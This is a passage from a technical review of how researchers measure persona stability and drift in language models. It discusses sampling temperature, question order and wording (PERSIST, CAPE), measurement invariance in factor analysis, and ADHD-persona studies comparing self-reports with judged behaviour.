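Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more repeatable because the model always picks its most probable token. Lin points out that rounding differences and changes to the provider's servers can still alter the output. The larger problem is that this setting hides how close the model was to giving a different answer.

Suppose a persona prompt doesn't mention children, and the model would answer "yes" 51% of the time and "no" 49% when asked whether it has any. At temperature 1, which samples from these probabilities unchanged, two runs agree only about half the time. At temperature 0, the model answers "yes" on every run and seems perfectly reliable. If forty rounds of conversation then lower the probability of "yes" to 49%, every answer at temperature 0 switches to "no", and a tiny shift looks like a complete change of persona. A much larger shift,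 from 95% to 55%, would not change any of those answers.

PICon's last test, which set the temperature to 0 and asked the questions in a new order, supports the same conclusion. The more reliable groups improved slightly, but OpenCharacter fell from 0.59 to 0.40 and the model trained for consistency fell from 0.31 to 0.15. The new order probably caused these drops, since temperature 0 leaves little randomness, though each drop is only about two standard errors. The test also did not measure the effect of rewording a question.

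It is better to test at the temperature users will get, and to repeat the test enough times to measure how much the scores vary. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the average is precise enough, for example to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5, that precision takes about 24 runs.

### How reliable people are

People are not perfectly consistent either. On the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire, the correlation between scores eight weeks apart is 0.76 to 0.84, according to Lin's review. Answers to single questions are less consistent. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered the same survey questions twice, about four weeks apart, and the correlation was 0.61.

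Models show a similar gap in reliability between single questions and averages. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 50 models that answered three questions twice in identical wording. They gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.55. The correlation was 0.915 for an average over 35 questions that appeared in two questionnaires. A drift study that relies on one question per persona therefore has a much noisier measure than a study that averages over dozens.

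Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, concluded that models are much less stable than people, but the variances they relied on don't support this. They gave 60 people the Big Five Inventory-2 twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.90. They ran four models 100 times each and used the variance of the scores, but a variance in points can't be compared with a correlation. An ICC across the four models, calculated from the published averages and variances, ranges from 0.76 for extraversion to 0.96 for conscientiousness, about as high as the human correlations. This doesn't show that models are as stable as people, because four models chosen to differ in size and language are a small and unusually varied sample.

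The human figures also reflect real change, since people's moods and lives can change in two months. A model is rerun without that gap, so a coefficient of 0.80 is a weaker result for a model than for a person.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean the persona is accurate. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated survey respondents, each from the details of one real person. The simulated answers varied little between runs, with a variance only 12% as large as the variance in real people's answers that the persona details could not explain. Yet their correlation with the real person's answers was just 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The models reliably gave the answer typical of someone with that profile, which was often not the answer the real person had given.

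## Reordering and rewording personality questions: PERSIST

If a researcher asks a model the same question early and late in a conversation, the model may copy its first answer. Rewording the question makes copying less likely, but it also creates a second version of the test, which may produce different scores even if the model's persona hasn't changed. Psychologists call the agreement between two versions of a test parallel-forms reliability.

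Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe the direct way to measure it. The researcher builds two forms of a test to the same specification, gives both to the same people on the same day and correlates the scores. If a few days pass between the forms, day-to-day changes also lower the correlation. Lee and Harris let the researcher decide what counts as a repetition of the test, since that depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. A researcher needs scores that hold up across wordings to conclude that a chatbot is still warm at round 40, and not just that it gives the same rating to one sentence about warmth.

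Even a perfect correlation between the forms isn't enough for a drift test, because one form could still give every persona a lower score by a constant amount. If a study used that form late in the conversation and the other early, it would report drift in personas that had not changed.

### 250 orders of the same questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested how much such changes in form affect a model's scores. Using their framework, PERSIST, they collected over two million answers from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory, such as "Is talkative", and on the 27 statements of the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

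In the main test, each model received the statements one at a time in a single conversation and replied to each with a single digit. Tosato and colleagues repeated this with 250 random orders at temperature 0 and calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each statement. The "order effect" comes from the earlier statements and answers in the conversation, because if each statement had its own session, the model would see the same prompt whatever the order.

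Larger models gave less variable answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models) had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points. A model that answered a question with 4 in 225 of the orders and 5 in the other 25 would have a standard deviation of 0.3. In a 2025 preprint, Tosato and colleagues had reported standard deviations above 0.4 for models this large and written that reordering shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale. The final version omits the 20% claim.

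The effect on a trait score depends on whether the answers move together. A Big Five trait score is the average of about nine answers. If each answer varied independently by 0.3, the score would vary by only 0.3/√9, or 0.1, but if all nine moved together, it would vary by the full 0.3. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, found that the pattern of correlations between GPT-4o's answers depends heavily on question order, so we can't safely assume that the answers vary independently.

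Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". A spread of 0.3 is weak evidence for this, because people's answers can vary more than that when they retake a survey. If answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 point across people, the retest correlation of 0.61 from *Item-Mean Surrogates* implies an error of √(1 − 0.61), or about 0.62 points, in each answer, though some of that will be real change. The results for small models, which often varied by more than 0.3, are better evidence for the claim.

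People do seem less sensitive to the order of personality and diary questions. *Routinely randomize potential sources of measurement reactivity*, a diary study that followed over 1,300 people for up to 70 days, found that item order made a negligible difference. Order can matter more in opinion polls. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 68% of respondents called Al Gore honest when asked about him first, but only 60% did when asked right after a question about Bill Clinton. In Kang's own test, a small Qwen model gave near-certain answers to 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and some of those answers flipped when the order changed.

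### Wording, persona and reasoning

Tosato and colleagues present most of the other effects as significance tests and charts, so the sizes given here are approximate. They had a model write 100 rewordings of each question, which two of the researchers checked. In models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording produced a larger spread than reordering did, but the difference was small, mostly within 0.2 points on the charts. Smaller models showed no significant difference. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording changed questionnaire scores more than adding a line of role-play did.

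The spread may arise because the questions make little sense for a machine. To test this, Tosato and colleagues reworded the statements written for humans, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The spread stayed about the same, differing by no more than roughly 0.15 points in the charts.

Models answered more consistently than the standard assistant when told to be a Buddhist monk, and less consistently when told to be a person with schizophrenia. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers intend. But a model given the schizophrenia prompt may answer erratically because it is following instructions, and in the preprint, answers from an antisocial persona did not vary significantly more than the assistant's.

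Reasoning, in which a model writes out its thoughts before answering, generally increased the spread. This test added OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and two Claude models. As their reasoning effort rose, the GPT-OSS models became more variable but also more certain of each digit they chose. Tosato and colleagues explain that a model produces different justifications on different runs, which lead to different answers. Within each run, the justification largely determines the digit before the model writes it, so the model is more certain of its choice.

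Random sampling may account for part of this increase. The reasoning test ran at temperature 0.6. At that setting, a model that answers immediately makes one random choice per question, but a reasoning model may make hundreds, so its answers could vary between runs even if the questions always came in the same order. Rerunning a single order many times would show how much of the spread comes from chance rather than reordering.

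Conversation history had the largest charted effect. Tosato and colleagues measured this effect with reworded questions, because reordering changes nothing when each question has its own session. Keeping the history increased the spread by up to about 0.8 points in models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it by up to about 0.2 points in larger ones.

The result for larger models comes from only four of them, although the published p-value is below 0.001. With four pairs of values, the test that Tosato and colleagues used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so they must have counted each model's 71 questions as separate cases, as the preprint does for rewording. The result is therefore convincing for those four models but is much weaker evidence about large models in general. The larger models also gave more extreme ratings, and an answer of 5 can vary in only one direction,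 so part of their consistency may come from answering near the ends of the scale.

### CAPE and the effect of history

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, reached a more favourable conclusion about conversation history. They gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, either starting a new session for each question or keeping all earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They ran each version three times, changing one feature of the test between runs but keeping the questions in the same order. The table gives the percentage of questions that received the same score in all three runs.

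| Model | Reworded questions, no history | Reworded questions, with history | Reordered answer options, no history | Reordered answer options, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 60 | 12 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 85 | 45 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58 | 65 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 | 65 | 24 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 51 | 8 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 73 | 33 | 36 |
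| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 | 63 | 54 | 67 |

Sandhan and colleagues also varied the temperature, the wording of the answer options and the instructions. Across all five kinds of change, conversation history raised agreement in 26 of the 35 comparisons and lowered it in eight. Three of those eight were for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model whose size is public.

They attribute this to models treating their earlier answers as examples to follow. To test this, they replaced all the earlier answers with "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", an option the models had chosen only two or three times in 120 questions. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Much of the agreement in the table may therefore come from models following their earlier answers.

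The more consistent answers also weren't much more accurate. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played 32 fictional characters, history raised exact agreement between runs from 35% to 51%. The average error against human ratings of the same characters fell only from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers. With history, both GPT models gave more repeatable answers, but their personality profiles also changed substantially.

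Trajectory consistency, one of CAPE's new measures, would not detect this kind of change between runs. It rescales every run to the same mean and spread before comparing them, so a shift in all of a run's ratings does not affect it. The same is true of the consistency form of the ICC.

### Same history or different histories

PERSIST and CAPE conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Their results are most comparable for the effect of history on reworded questions, where both found that it generally helped larger models but not small ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, is an exception, and reasoning models may be another. Sandhan and colleagues tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 separately and found that its agreement fell from 64% to 14% with history. They left it out of their main results, which matters because many leading models now reason before they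 answer.

The studies differ mainly in how they handle question order. CAPE's main test measures whether runs with the same sequence of questions agree, whereas PERSIST's measures how far answers spread when the sequence changes. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates itself 5 for talkativeness after a run of flattering questions and 3 after a run of unflattering ones. With a fixed order, it might answer 5 on all three runs, which is perfect agreement. If half of 250 random orders put the flattering questions first, it would answer 5 in 125 of them and 3 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 1.

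Sandhan and colleagues found some of this when they changed the question order in a separate test. The GPT models' trait scores hardly changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when all the questions about one trait were grouped together. The spread across conversation histories is usually more relevant to a developer, because customers have different conversations.

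### Changing the probe between early and late

A drift test that changes its probe partway through can go wrong in either direction. Suppose that version A of a warmth question scores 0.4 points higher than version B, and that the persona really does lose 0.2 points of warmth over the conversation. (These numbers are invented.)

| Version of the question | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
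| A | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.4 |

A researcher who asks form A early and form B late sees a fall of 0.6, three times the real drift. With B early and A late, the score rises by 0.2 and the persona seems to have become warmer. In studies of people, researchers often give half the group each order so that the difference between the forms cancels out. Here, −0.6 and +0.2 average to −0.2, the real drift.

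A better design is possible with models, because a researcher can keep the probes out of the conversation, as Li and colleagues did, and ask each version of the question in a separate copy of the conversation at each point. If the scores on both versions fall by 0.2, the drift probably isn't due to the wording. If only one score falls, the conversation has changed how the model responds to that wording, and a single number for drift would be misleading. CAPE gives a reason to expect this second result, since GPT-4 Turbo's answers depended much less on wording once it had a conversation history to follow.

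Question order also needs care when the probe is a whole questionnaire. If the late questionnaire uses a different order from the early one, scores may differ because each answer follows different earlier answers, even if the preceding chat had no effect. Using the same order both times avoids this, but the result may hold only for that order. Averaging over many random orders at both points is safer.

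Random orders can reveal drift within the questionnaire, because each question appears sometimes early and sometimes late. If PERSIST's 44 Big Five questions fill one conversation, each appears among the first ten in about 57 of the 250 orders, and among the last ten equally often. With a standard deviation of 0.3 in a question's ratings, the difference between its average early and late ratings has a standard error of about 0.06, so a shift of 0.12 points would be detectable. Tosato and colleagues report the spread over all orders but not the averages by position. Comparing those averages would separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of the question itself, but only in conversations made up of personality ratings.

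## Whether a questionnaire still measures the same thing: measurement invariance

A questionnaire can show drift that isn't there even if its wording and order stay the same. "I feel comfortable around people" is a good test of extraversion as long as the answer depends on how extraverted the persona is. But suppose a chatbot has become much less likely to say it has feelings after sixty rounds of questions about tax. It would give the statement a lower rating, although it might be as outgoing with its users as before.

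A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the same level of a trait produces the same answers, apart from chance, in any group and at any time. Psychologists check for invariance before they compare groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Researchers studying language models have mostly asked the more basic question of whether questionnaires written for people measure the same traits in models at all.

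### From a trait to an answer

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, set out the usual model of how a trait produces an answer:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

An item is a single question or statement. The trait, such as extraversion, cannot be observed directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one point. The intercept reflects how readily respondents agree with the statement whatever their level of the trait, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer.

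If an item has an intercept of 1.0 and a loading of 0.8, a persona with a trait level of 3 scores 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, leaving out the error. (These numbers and those in the next three paragraphs are invented.) If the intercept falls to 0.6 by a late round, the score becomes 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. The trait is still 3, but a researcher who assumed a constant intercept would conclude that it had fallen by 0.4/0.8, or half a point.

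A changing intercept can also hide drift. If the trait falls to 2.5 while the intercept rises to 1.4, the score is 1.4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.4, the same as at the start.

A change in the loading is harder to spot because it affects some personas more than others. Suppose the loading falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the intercept stays at 1.0.

| Persona | Trait, early and late | Early score | Late score | Apparent drift |
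|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extraverted | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Mildly introverted | 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

Neither persona has changed, but the extraverted one seems to have drifted twice as far as the introverted one, and the two now look more alike. A researcher could easily mistake this for personas fading towards the model's default manner.

The formal definition, which Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, covers all these cases. For every trait level y and every group g,

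F(item scores | trait = y, group = g) = F(item scores | trait = y)

where F is the distribution of the scores. Once the trait is known, the group gives no further information about the answers. In a study of drift, the "groups" are the early and late rounds.

### Four levels of invariance

The usual test uses confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which items belong to which trait, and a program finds the loadings and other values that best reproduce the observed relationships between the items. To compare two groups, the researcher fits the model to both at once, then requires more and more of its values to be equal across the groups. If requiring certain values to be equal makes the fit much worse, the groups probably differ in those values.

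*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the whole sequence on answers a language model generated for simulated men and women. The table gives the comparative fit index (CFI) at each step. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.01 from one step to the next suggests that the newly added requirement does not hold.

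| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The general structure of the test | 0.954 |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much a trait varies, and how it relates to other traits | 0.953 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait | 0.932 |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of raw scores | 0.931 |

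Requiring equal loadings barely lowered the CFI, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.021. The chi-square statistic, another measure of misfit, shows the same pattern. If a requirement is true, chi-square should rise by about the number of values it constrains, which was 19 in both cases. It rose by 37 for the loadings and by 273 for the intercepts. Simulated men and women with the same level of a trait therefore answered some of the items differently, so a difference between their average scores might not reflect a difference in the trait. The paper reported only "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still counted its hypothesis of invariance as supported.

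A study of drift usually compares an early average with a late one, so it needs scalar invariance. If only a few intercepts differ, researchers often use partial invariance, which means letting those intercepts vary and basing the comparison on the remaining items.

### Do human traits carry over to models?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

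To demonstrate the problem, they gave GPT-4 the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times at temperature 1, with no persona. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which answers vary without using any prior grouping of the items. They focused on the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and at most 0.22 on any other trait. In GPT-4's answers, it loaded about equally on open-mindedness (0.25) and neuroticism (0.24). Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item, but only 6% in GPT-4's (the squares of the loadings).

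This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are standardised loadings, which depend on how much the respondents differ:

standardised loading = loading × (standard deviation of the trait / standard deviation of the item score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the item works identically in people and in GPT-4, with an unstandardised loading of 1 and an error variance of 1. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.75 among people, the standardised loading is 0.75/√(0.75² + 1), or 0.60. If its standard deviation is only 0.26 across the runs of GPT-4, the standardised loading is 0.25. These are the two published values, so the difference between them could mean only that a hundred runs of GPT-4 differ about a third as much in open-mindedness as 470 people do. That is plausible, since GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run to 18 of the 60 items, which had to be left out.

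An earlier study from the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), is more convincing because its respondents differed more. Three models answered the same questionnaire while playing 100 different personas, each made up of a few short statements such as "I love to hike." The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the answers fit the five traits found in humans. The table shows the results when the models could see their earlier answers. RMSEA measures misfit and should be 0.06 or lower, and Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items for one trait agree with one another.

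| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Neither the language models' answers nor people's came close to a CFI of 0.95, though the figures for people come from a different Big Five questionnaire. Human answers to the Big Five Inventory-2 fit acceptably or nearly so under a more detailed statistical model, which divides each trait into three parts and allows for a general tendency to agree. The program could not find a solution when fitting that model to the language models' answers. Comparing groups makes sense only if the statistical model fits each group separately, so the 2023 study did not go on to test metric, scalar or strict invariance.

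The sample was also small for this kind of analysis. A five-trait model of 60 items has to estimate 130 values (60 loadings, 60 error variances and 10 correlations between traits) from 100 personas. With so few respondents, the CFI tends to come out too low. This might explain the gap between GPT-4 and people, but probably not the wider gap between Llama 2 and people.

Llama 2's alpha of 0.94 does not prove validity, because answers to different items can correlate for reasons other than the intended trait. If a model rated every statement by how flattering it was, its answers about sociability, energy and assertiveness would correlate strongly without measuring extraversion.

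The 2023 study also measured how readily models agree with opposite statements, using a 50-item questionnaire and no personas. After reversing the scores of items such as "I am introverted", it subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the others. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would score 4, and one who answered consistently would score about 0. The average was close to 0 among a million people who had taken the questionnaire online. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5.

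In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used larger samples. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and to three GPT models, each run about 400 times without personas. One questionnaire had 60 items on six traits, and the other had 42 items on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. On the first, the human answers fitted the six-trait model only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5, the program estimated correlations between traits that were greater than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo could not be analysed because its answers to some items never varied.

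When Peereboom and colleagues searched the answers for any structure, the largest factor in both remaining models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. The models' answers seemed to vary together more by the direction of an item's wording than by its subject. Neither model's answers on the dark traits were suitable for factor analysis. Average scores alone would have suggested that GPT-3.5 was more sadistic than people. But GPT-3.5's runs with higher scores for honesty and humility also tended to have higher scores for the dark traits, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57.

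### The case for human questionnaires

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They tested each questionnaire with 1,250 prompt variants, which combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. They presented each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

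For GPT-4o, the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait was 0.90, while the average for different traits was 0.42. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B did about as well, with 0.90 and 0.39. For models not trained to follow instructions, correlations between two measures of the same trait were near zero.

Serapio-García and colleagues did not run a confirmatory factor analysis. They argued that it was unnecessary if scores related to other measures as expected, and that 50 biographies repeated across many prompts do not vary like a random sample of individuals. They did run an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution". In the two best models, over 72% of the items loaded at least 0.30 on their intended trait, compared with under 45% in two weaker models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. For GPT-4o, the traits found by the analysis correlated with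 the usual scores at 0.90 for openness but only 0.41 for extraversion.

The 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues took its personas from an earlier version of this work, so the personas don't explain the disagreement. Some of the difference comes from the models, since GPT-4o is newer than the GPT-4 they tested, and some from different standards of proof. Two questionnaires can agree because both measure extraversion or because both pick up the same bias, such as a preference for flattering answers. The correlation of about 0.4 between different traits is consistent with some shared bias, but not much more than in people. In a meta-analysis of human data used in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), correlations between the Big Five traits average 0.31 in absolute value.

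Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object to the whole approach. They point out that people often fail these tests too, and that one standard personality questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures. They compare factor analysis to a microscope and argue that researchers need a telescope, which could show whether simulated personalities are getting closer to human ones.

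More recent evidence supports them in part. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compared how traits correlate with one another in people and in three models. The patterns from the two human samples agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.558. DeepSeek-V3.2's pattern had a correlation of 0.432 with the human one. GPT-4o-mini's correlations had the same sign as the human ones 69% of the time, compared with 72% between the human samples. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did not reproduce the human pattern.

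All this matters a great deal to researchers who want models to stand in for people in surveys, but it matters less for drift, because a drift study compares a model with itself. A questionnaire could still detect drift even if its structure in a model looks nothing like its structure in people, provided that the model's structure is the same early and late in the conversation. Writing the questionnaire for machines may also help. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) found that a short version of the Big Five Inventory-2 had low reliability and no interpretable structure when applied to conversational agents, whereas a questionnaire designed for artificial personalities did have an interpretable structure.

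### Runs, personas or models

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. In psychology a respondent is a person, but in research on language models it can be a run, a persona or a model, and this choice can determine the result.

Suppose one persona is talkative and outgoing and answers 4 or 5 to a question about each trait, while another is neither and answers 1 or 2. Each persona picks between its two numbers at random on each question. The answers to the two questions correlate strongly across the two personas, so a factor analysis of many such personas would find an extraversion factor. If one persona is run repeatedly, its answers to the two questions have zero correlation, and a factor analysis of those runs would find no common factor. Both results are correct, but only the first is evidence about whether the questionnaire can tell personas apart.

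The negative results from Peereboom and colleagues, and the GPT-4 demonstration in *Position*, come from repeated runs. Peereboom and colleagues suggested that a model may be more like one individual than a population, and noted that nobody can validate a test on a single individual. They argued that even then, the correlations between honesty and the dark traits should have been negative, and in GPT-3.5 they were not. That does not follow, because a person who is honest overall may still give slightly higher ratings on every item on some days, and the correlations across days would then be positive.

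Personas vary more, but the researcher decides how. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* drew its personas' trait levels from the correlations in the human meta-analysis. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.43 in humans, so agreeable personas tended to be conscientious too. If a model follows such prompts faithfully, its answers will show the human correlations between traits, but that is no evidence that it would produce them without the prompts. The biographies in Serapio-García and colleagues' study have the opposite weakness, because a detail such as a favourite holiday of Halloween gives little indication of how agreeable the persona is.

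When testing whether a questionnaire can tell models apart, each model should count as one respondent, but there are few models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) ran a questionnaire written for models 30 times on each of 25 models. It looked for factors in half of the runs, which gave 375 sets of answers, and weighted each set by 1/15 so that each model counted as one respondent. Without the weights, the analysis would have treated 15 nearly identical sets of answers from each model as independent respondents.

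Models may also differ from one another along different dimensions than people do. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gave its 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. Models at one end of this dimension were more willing to attribute conscious experiences to themselves and gave less socially desirable answers. A model's answer to "I feel comfortable around people" may therefore reflect its willingness to claim feelings more than its sociability. If that willingness changes over a conversation, the intercepts of many such items will change with it.

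Developers who want to know whether personas hold should usually treat each persona as a respondent and test every model separately. Repeated runs still help estimate the error in each persona's score. If a study pools runs, personas and models in one analysis, a change in the loadings could come from any of the three.

### Early and late in the same conversation

No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance across the turns of a conversation. Several have repeated a questionnaire and compared the average scores. For example, *Stable Personas* (2026) compared turns 6 and 18, and *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) compared turns 3, 6 and 9. A stable average suggests that the trait held, but the trait can change while the average stays the same, as in the earlier example with a rising intercept.

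The results of *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) call for a test of measurement invariance. Five models played patients and filled in a standard eating disorder questionnaire more than once during a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, starting at the third. Scores rose in four of the models, mostly on the items about restraint, meaning attempts to limit eating. If the simulated disorder had become more severe in general, the other items should have risen too. Either the simulated patients were trying harder to limit their eating, or the conversation made the models more likely to agree with statements about restraint. A developer who saw only the total score couldn't tell which had happened and might wrongly conclude that the whole persona had become more extreme.

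*Talk2AI* (2026) comes closest to a full test over time, but it tested people who talk to chatbots. It gave two questionnaires to 770 people in four waves of a study on persuasion by AI. Both questionnaires passed the scalar step, with drops in CFI of 0.010 and 0.011, right at the usual limit. For one of them, the basic model did not fit well (RMSEA = 0.110) even before the researchers required anything to be equal across waves.

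A similar test for models would also have to control question order, because order affects the correlations from which the program estimates the loadings. Yuan had GPT-4o answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as an American and as a Chinese American. Randomising the questions weakened results based on average trait scores by 21%, while a mismatch in question order weakened those based on correlations between answers by 42%. These figures seem to describe how well each kind of data distinguished the two personas. With a shared order, the correlations recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the averages. Questionnaires given early and late in a conversation could therefore fail the metric step if their questions were in different orders, even if the conversation had no effect.

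A workable design would give a few hundred personas a short questionnaire at round 1 and again at round 60, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. Because the same personas answer twice, the analysis has to allow the errors on each question to be correlated between the two rounds. With 300 personas and 12 questions, the questionnaire would produce 7,200 answers, far fewer than PERSIST collected, in addition to the 18,000 replies in the conversations.

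Researchers can also set a model's persona deliberately, which they can't do with people. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts for nine levels of each trait, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and in 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, questionnaire scores closely followed the prompted level. A drift study could use the same nine levels and plot each question's score against them in an early round and again in a late one. If only one question's line moved, the change would probably be in how that question works, not in the persona. If all the lines became flatter, either the persona prompt would be having less effect or the questions would have become less sensitive to the persona.

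A questionnaire alone can't always show which of these has happened. Suppose two questions have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, and their intercepts fall by 0.4 and 0.2. A half-point fall in the trait would lower the two scores by the same amounts, so an invariance test would miss the change in intercepts, and the lower scores would be mistaken for drift. Reverse-scored questions help if the cause is a growing tendency to agree or disagree, because that tendency pushes their scores in the opposite direction. They don't help if the model has begun to describe itself differently while behaving as before. To detect that, researchers have to compare its answers with its behaviour.

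## Self-reports against observed behaviour: the ADHD persona experiments

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared self-reports with observed behaviour in personas with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They chose ADHD partly because it is far from a chatbot's usual manner, so any slide back towards that manner should be visible. ADHD also has a clinical questionnaire with matching versions for the patient and an observer. Over a conversation, the personas' self-descriptions hardly changed, but their behaviour became less and less like ADHD.

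### One scale, two sources

The study tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A system prompt described an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and a fourth condition used no persona. Each description came in three formats: plain sentences, a paraphrase of them, and ratings such as "Inattention (6/7)".

In the first experiment, each model wrote an account of a typical workday and then rated itself on 12 items from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 36. Three LLM judges (Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini) read the account without seeing the persona prompt and filled in the observer's version. Across 3,473 accounts, the high personas averaged 29.0 in their own ratings and 20.0 in the judges' ratings.

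The second experiment used 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, or nine messages from each side. Both ratings took place after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Judges, turn 6 | Judges, turn 12 | Judges, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
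| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

For the high personas, self-reports rose by 0.2 points while the judges' scores fell by 3.5. The fall is roughly 15 standard errors across about 400 conversations, too large to be due to chance.

The bottom row gives good reason to distrust the self-reports. A model with no persona reported almost as many symptoms as the moderate persona (14.9 against 16.8), but the judges saw hardly any (1.4 against 13.2). A model with a persona also has the description in its context window each time it fills in the questionnaire. The group's follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, argues that the models do more than copy this description, because their answers also fit the persona on items it doesn't cover, such as avoiding new challenges for lack of confidence. But most of the prompts name ADHD, and a model can infer the rest from what people with ADHD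 tend to report. A steady self-report may therefore mean only that the model can still read its prompt, just as models in other tests could restate rules they were breaking.

### Differences between models and prompts

The size of the fall depended heavily on the model.

| Model | High persona, change in judges' score | Moderate persona, change in judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −5.5 | −4.7 |
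| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.8 | −3.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
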